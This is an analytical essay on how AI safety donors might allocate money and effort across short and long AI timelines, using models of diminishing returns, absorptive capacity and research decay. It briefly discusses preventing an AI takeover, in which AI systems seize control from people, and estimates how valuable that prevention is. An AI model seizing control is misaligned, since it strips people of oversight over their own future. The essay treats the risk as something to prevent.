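| End of 2027 | A current leading company in the United States | Much like early 2026, with no major US government spending on safety research and no binding international agreements | The field is fairly rich but can't use most of its money in time |
| End of 2035 | Probably the United States, possibly China | Governments and companies have had about a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower | There is time to build organisations and perhaps to hire AI researchers |
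| End of 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI has been part of the economy for a long time | The field has had 20 more years to gather money, but may lack great ways to spend it |

The note compares the "leverage" of work in each scenario, meaning the impact the work would have if that scenario came true. It does not address how likely each scenario is.

Forethought thinks a shortage of people will matter more than a shortage of money in 2027. It would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars with so little time to start projects or train researchers. With more time, donors can increase their spending gradually, and new organisations and research agendas can grow large enough to use the money.

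Forethought also asks how valuable it would be to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. That depends on how well things would go afterwards. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them:

- that fewer than about 20 people don't end up controlling nearly all the world's resources
- that the world avoids other catastrophes, such as wars and engineered pandemics
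- that people with good enough values hold some of the power
- that they don't then go wrong, for example by fixing their values too early or failing to cooperate with people who hold different ones

Mia's figures for 2035 are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to about 0.27, compared with 0.21 for 2027. Will's results are much lower, at 0.068 for 2035 and 0.044 for 2027. So preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Mia's numbers and 54% more on Will's. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

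Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well do that, but it doubts that funders can. It concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best at the short end of that range and funding best at the long end. For work that would improve the future if no takeover happens, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

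Mia calls several of her numbers in the note "illegible guesses", and Forethought says that making the estimates on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. This seems to be a small arithmetic error, and it somewhat overstates her preference for 2035 over 2045.

A bigger problem for donors is that the note's claim about absorbing money is a judgement about tens of billions of dollars, while funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The field could be unable to use $30 billion by the end of 2027 and still have excellent projects that need $50,000. So the claim is a good reason for the owner of a huge fortune to doubt that they can spend it all in a year, but it is of very little use to an ordinary donor deciding on the next grant.

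### How much a field can take on in a few years

Chuzeville modeled the delay between money becoming available and the field being able to use it. In the main scenario, annual funding for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level. The field can use only $920 million well in 2028. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. By 2035, it could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice the annual funding.

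On these figures, donors who expect transformative AI in 2030 would see more money than projects to spend it on until then. Donors who expect it in 2040 would see the same surplus for a few years, followed by a shortage of money. The best funding opportunities would run out sooner under the shorter timeline because the field's capacity to use money wouldn't have caught up with the funding available.

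The capacity figures are assumptions, though, and the early ones may be too low. Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and reports finding many opportunities it is excited about. Some of those commitments will cover several years, and Chuzeville uses a narrow definition of AI safety, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Chuzeville's assumption that less than $1 billion could be spent well in 2028 looks pessimistic.

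Coefficient Giving also has plenty of ideas for short-timeline work. In May 2026 it said it wanted someone to start dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised auditors. If these projects lack founders and grantmakers, more money without more people would bring a low return. This supports Forethought's view that the main shortage is of people.

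### Why the first dollar may do more under short timelines

The strongest opposing argument comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which compared safety work for AI that would arrive within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that would arrive in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Far more people will have a chance to work on the later problem before anyone needs the solution. If returns diminish with the total amount of work, an extra year of research therefore achieves more on the "soon" problem, because that problem will get less work overall.

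His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

- p is the probability of facing the problem.
- n is how relevant work done now will turn out to be.
- r is the total work the problem will eventually receive, including future work.

The last ratio, unlike the others, is inverted because more total work lowers the marginal return. Cotton-Barratt assumes the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so doubling the total halves the value of the next unit.

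He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought AI was much less likely to arrive soon.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much has already been done rather than on the eventual total. The median estimate was that the soon problem had received a third as much past work as the later one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the soon problem about two thirds as valuable as work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

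The individual estimates varied widely. The first model favours later work by about 6.5 to 1 with the median probability and the lowest estimates for the other two terms. Probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. If a donor thinks the two periods are equally likely and keeps the other medians, the first model favours soon work by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. But these medians are for periods of 20 and 50 years, so they aren't good estimates for a choice between 2028 and 2036.

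The argument also depends on short-timeline work being neglected, which is less obvious now than it was in 2015. Many people in the field expect transformative AI within a few years, and the largest funder has a team for that possibility. Governments and most companies still give this scenario little attention, so the world as a whole may be neglecting it while AI safety donors are not.

### What could crowd or spoil long-timeline work

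If timelines are long, other funders may pay for the same work. Forethought expects governments, philanthropists and other institutions to spend more, and more wisely, on preventing an AI takeover as they become aware of the risk. The risk will probably also be lower, so an extra dollar will reduce it by less. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) reported in October that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Most of any money from them that goes to AI safety will come too late for a 2027 scenario.

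The comparison between two-year and ten-year timelines depends heavily on what other donors spend. Suppose they already spend $1.85 billion a year in both scenarios, and a new donor adds $2 billion in total. Yearly spending becomes $2.85 billion over two years or $2.05 billion over ten. The new donor's last dollar then does about 1.3 times as much good over ten years as over two, compared with 3.1 times for a sole funder. If other donors instead averaged $5 billion a year on the ten-year timeline, the last dollar would do about 1.5 times as much good over two years as over ten. The number of years left therefore makes little difference to a small donor's return unless it also changes what everyone else spends.

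The crowding argument would be weaker if AI progress stalled and AI companies crashed, because much of the expected money would disappear.

Research can also go out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, which they converted to a loss of about 3–12% a year. At those rates, research done today would lose 6–21% of its value in two years and 26–70% in ten. A donor with long timelines should therefore value work on current models less, though results that help people do better research later may keep more of their value.

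Some steps have to happen in sequence, whatever the budget. Suppose each mentor can train one new mentor every five years. A field with 100 mentors could have 400 after ten years but would still have 100 after two. More money wouldn't shorten the five years, though it could bring in senior people from elsewhere. International agreements may be similar, since officials have to understand a problem before they can negotiate about it, and governments have to reach an agreement before anyone can enforce it.

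Such steps limit what funding can achieve under both timelines. If a project needs five years, extra money achieves almost nothing in a two-year scenario. In a ten-year scenario the project can succeed, but if a donor pays for all of it in the first year, most of the money may sit unused.

### How growth and AI labour change the calculation

The first calculation assumed that a given amount of spending buys the same progress every year. But new mentors or better tools could raise the whole curve, and outdated research or harder problems could lower it. The next table is again for a sole funder with an exponent of 0.3, but the curve now rises or falls by a fixed percentage each year. The funder spends more in better years to keep the marginal return equal across years.

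| Yearly change in the curve | Money that fits above the same bar, ten years compared with two | Marginal return on the same total, ten years compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 3.0 times | 2.2 times |
| No change | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 10% higher | 9.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 20% higher | 18 times | 7.7 times |

Growth therefore greatly increases how much money a ten-year donor can use. It raises the marginal return at any given total, but in every row, doubling the total still cuts that return to about 62% of its previous value.

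Higher spending lowers the marginal return, which counteracts the effect of growth in the field. If total spending rises by 30% a year, the curve has to rise by about 20% a year to keep the marginal return steady. Funders expect to give about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. To offset that, the curve would have to rise to 2.3 times its 2025 level in one year, which seems unlikely from hiring alone.

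AI labour could change the exponent. If it raised the exponent from 0.3 to 0.6, the sole funder's last dollar would do 1.9 times as much good if the budget were spent over ten years instead of two, down from 3.1 times. Spending the money over a short period would then waste less of it.

Forethought expects AI labour to favour longer timelines, because it thinks slower progress would leave a longer window in which people can safely employ human-level AI researchers without having to recruit each one. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, that window may be very short.

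But donors can already buy some AI labour. In April 2026, three months after Forethought's note, Anthropic's agents outperformed two researchers on an alignment problem that the agents could score automatically. Donors who expect short timelines can spend quickly on work like this, at least while people can still check the results. So today's AI labour helps short-timeline donors, while a long period with human-level AI researchers would help long-timeline donors more.

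### Probability and starting height

A donor also has to weigh how likely each scenario is. Suppose a donor thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving in two years and a 70% chance of arriving in ten. All else equal, a dollar of long-timeline work would be worth about 2.3 times as much on average as a dollar of short-timeline work, because the scenario it helps in is about 2.3 times as likely.

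For the new donor with $2 billion who joins existing funders, the last dollar did about 1.3 times as much good over ten years, which raises the total advantage of long-timeline work to about 2.9 times. Including Mia's and Will's estimates of how much more valuable success would be in the later scenario raises it to roughly 4 times. The curve for short-timeline work would then have to start about four times as high as the curve for long-timeline work for the donor to be indifferent between them.

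The first grants for short timelines might be valuable enough to make up for the lower probability of that scenario. Short-timeline projects can be easier to aim because donors know which companies and governments are likely to matter, though the median estimate Cotton-Barratt collected for this advantage was a factor of only 1.5. Any further advantage would have to come from higher risk or from important gaps that nobody else is filling. A donor who knows of such a gap can reasonably fund it even though short timelines are less likely.

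Halving the probability of a scenario halves the expected value of every grant that depends on it. More of those grants then fall below the funding bar, so good opportunities seem to run out sooner, but each doubling of spending still cuts the marginal return by the same proportion as before.

### Whether donors have already evened out the returns

Some donors argue that timing shouldn't matter much. If a large funder thought its last dollar in 2027 would do more good than its last dollar in 2030, it would move money from 2030 to 2027 until the two were equal. A small donor would then get about the same marginal return in either year.

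Even a perfect planner wouldn't make the two returns equal, because money saved for 2030 is useful only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has, and that a dollar saved today grows to $1.50. The planner should save until a dollar spent in 2030, if transformative AI hasn't arrived, would do a third more good than a dollar spent today, since 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.33 is about 1. Equal returns at current spending would also be no evidence about how fast returns fall as spending grows, because the next billion dollars could still achieve far less in one year than in the other.

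Funders' behaviour suggests that they haven't reached this balance. Coefficient Giving values money that organisations receive today more than money they receive in two years, but some of its funds go unused because it has too few grantmakers. Such a funder may know that spending sooner would be better but lack the staff to do it well.

The funder's AI safety commitments grew from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026, which allows a rough test. With an exponent of 0.3 and a fixed curve, that growth would cut the marginal return to less than a third of its 2024 level. Funding opportunities would have had to become about three and a half times as good for returns to be equal in both years. The opportunities did improve, because the field grew and AI systems raised more urgent problems. But the funder's staff have also said that a shortage of grantmakers held them back in the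 earlier period, so at least part of the increase probably made up for earlier underspending.

Getting the timing of spending wrong may do more damage under short timelines. Cook and Corlouer compared their best spending plan with spending a fixed 2% of capital a year on research and another 2% on influencing AI development. If the median date for AGI was 2030, the best plan was 12–39% better, depending on how hard it was to make AGI safe. If the median was 2050, it was only 2–12% better. The model has errors that make the exact figures unreliable, but it makes sense that slow spending would do more harm when there is less time to catch up.

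Other donors are still adjusting too. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that he usually gives half his income but was considering dipping into savings to give more that year. He expected money from Anthropic's employees to leave his favourite projects limited more by capacity than by funding. He imagined a charity that receives $1 million from other donors one year and $10 million the next. With an exponent of 0.3, that tenfold increase would cut the marginal return by about 80% unless the charity's capacity also grew.

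Coefficient Giving is making a similar move in global health on a much larger scale. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the organisation and Good Ventures would bring their support for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. They want to pay for good programmes now and develop larger ones that later donors can support. So large donors do try to even out returns over time, but they are still moving billions of dollars to do it. In the meantime, a donor who can act quickly in AI safety may find better-than-average opportunities, most likely in work that would lose its value within a year or two.

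### Four kinds of work

Whether returns fall faster under short or long timelines depends on what a grant pays for. Nobody has measured returns separately for each kind of work, so the comparisons here are inferred from how long each kind takes.

*Technical research on current models* is probably the easiest kind to expand under short timelines. An established group can spend more on computing and AI labour within weeks, and AI companies can apply the results to the systems they already have. Forethought thinks detailed plans for reducing risk with ready-to-use techniques are most valuable under short timelines. The marginal return still falls once senior researchers run out of time to direct and check the work. Under long timelines, the field has more time to train them, but a larger share of today's results may be out of date by the time they matter.

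*Policy work* can absorb money quickly in some forms, since lobbying and advertising firms already exist, but that money may not achieve much. The next American presidential election is in November 2028, so a donor who expects transformative AI by the end of 2027 can try to influence the officials now in office but can't help elect the next president in time. The number of those officials is limited, and a tenth meeting with the same person probably achieves less than the first. Long timelines add more elections and more routes to influence. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office, who may later move into more powerful posts.

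A donor's influence over AI development can also fade. At the rate in Cook and Corlouer's model, about 60% of it would remain after two years and 8% after ten. That rate may be realistic for a personal connection at an AI company, because the company could lose its lead or its staff. A law or a permanent government body should last longer, so they are better investments under long timelines.

*Training programmes* gain the most from extra time because the people they train can train others. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community would grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 over two years and 2.6 to 9.3 over ten. Short fellowships can still be useful under short timelines, since some fellows find jobs within months. But there are few mentors, so the returns from adding places probably fall quickly. Forethought points out that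 outreach to high school and college students has much less value in a 2027 scenario, because few of those students would be working on AI safety by then.

*Institution-building outside the United States* is often slow, and its value can depend on where transformative AI is developed. One estimate in Forethought's note gives the United States a 95% chance of developing it before China if it arrives in 2027, 80% if it arrives in 2035 and 50% if it arrives in 2045. On those numbers, Chinese institutions are ten times as likely to be directly responsible for the leading AI project in 2045 as in 2027. Forethought therefore sees more value in building a strong AI safety community in China under longer timelines. This area may also have few donors, so the first grants could bring high returns even if a new institute can't use much money at once.

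Supporting existing institutions abroad is quicker than founding new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's funding call received applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects, many of which could start without a new organisation. A donor with short timelines could fund more research like this at universities in Europe or Asia and leave new institutes to donors who expect to have more time.

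### No public count of grants by timeline

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety grants or staff by timeline. The closest substitute is how Coefficient Giving organises its teams, since one plans for short timelines and others hedge. Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, a profile of the short-timelines team's leader, describes the team's job as finding and carrying out new initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. The organisation doesn't publish a separate budget for the team.

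In an early job advertisement, *Chief of Staff, Short Timelines Special Projects* (autumn 2025), Open Philanthropy told applicants that the team needed to be able to carry out large projects as quickly as possible, and that it expected those projects to be unprecedented and poorly defined. The team therefore didn't have a long list of grants that only needed money, at least at the beginning.

Someone could use Trace, the database of past grants, to estimate roughly how much money has gone to work that would be useful within two years, within ten years, or later. For each grant, they would estimate the earliest date when an AI company or government could use the results. Many grants would belong in more than one group. The totals would show how crowded each kind of work is, but not how fast its returns fall.
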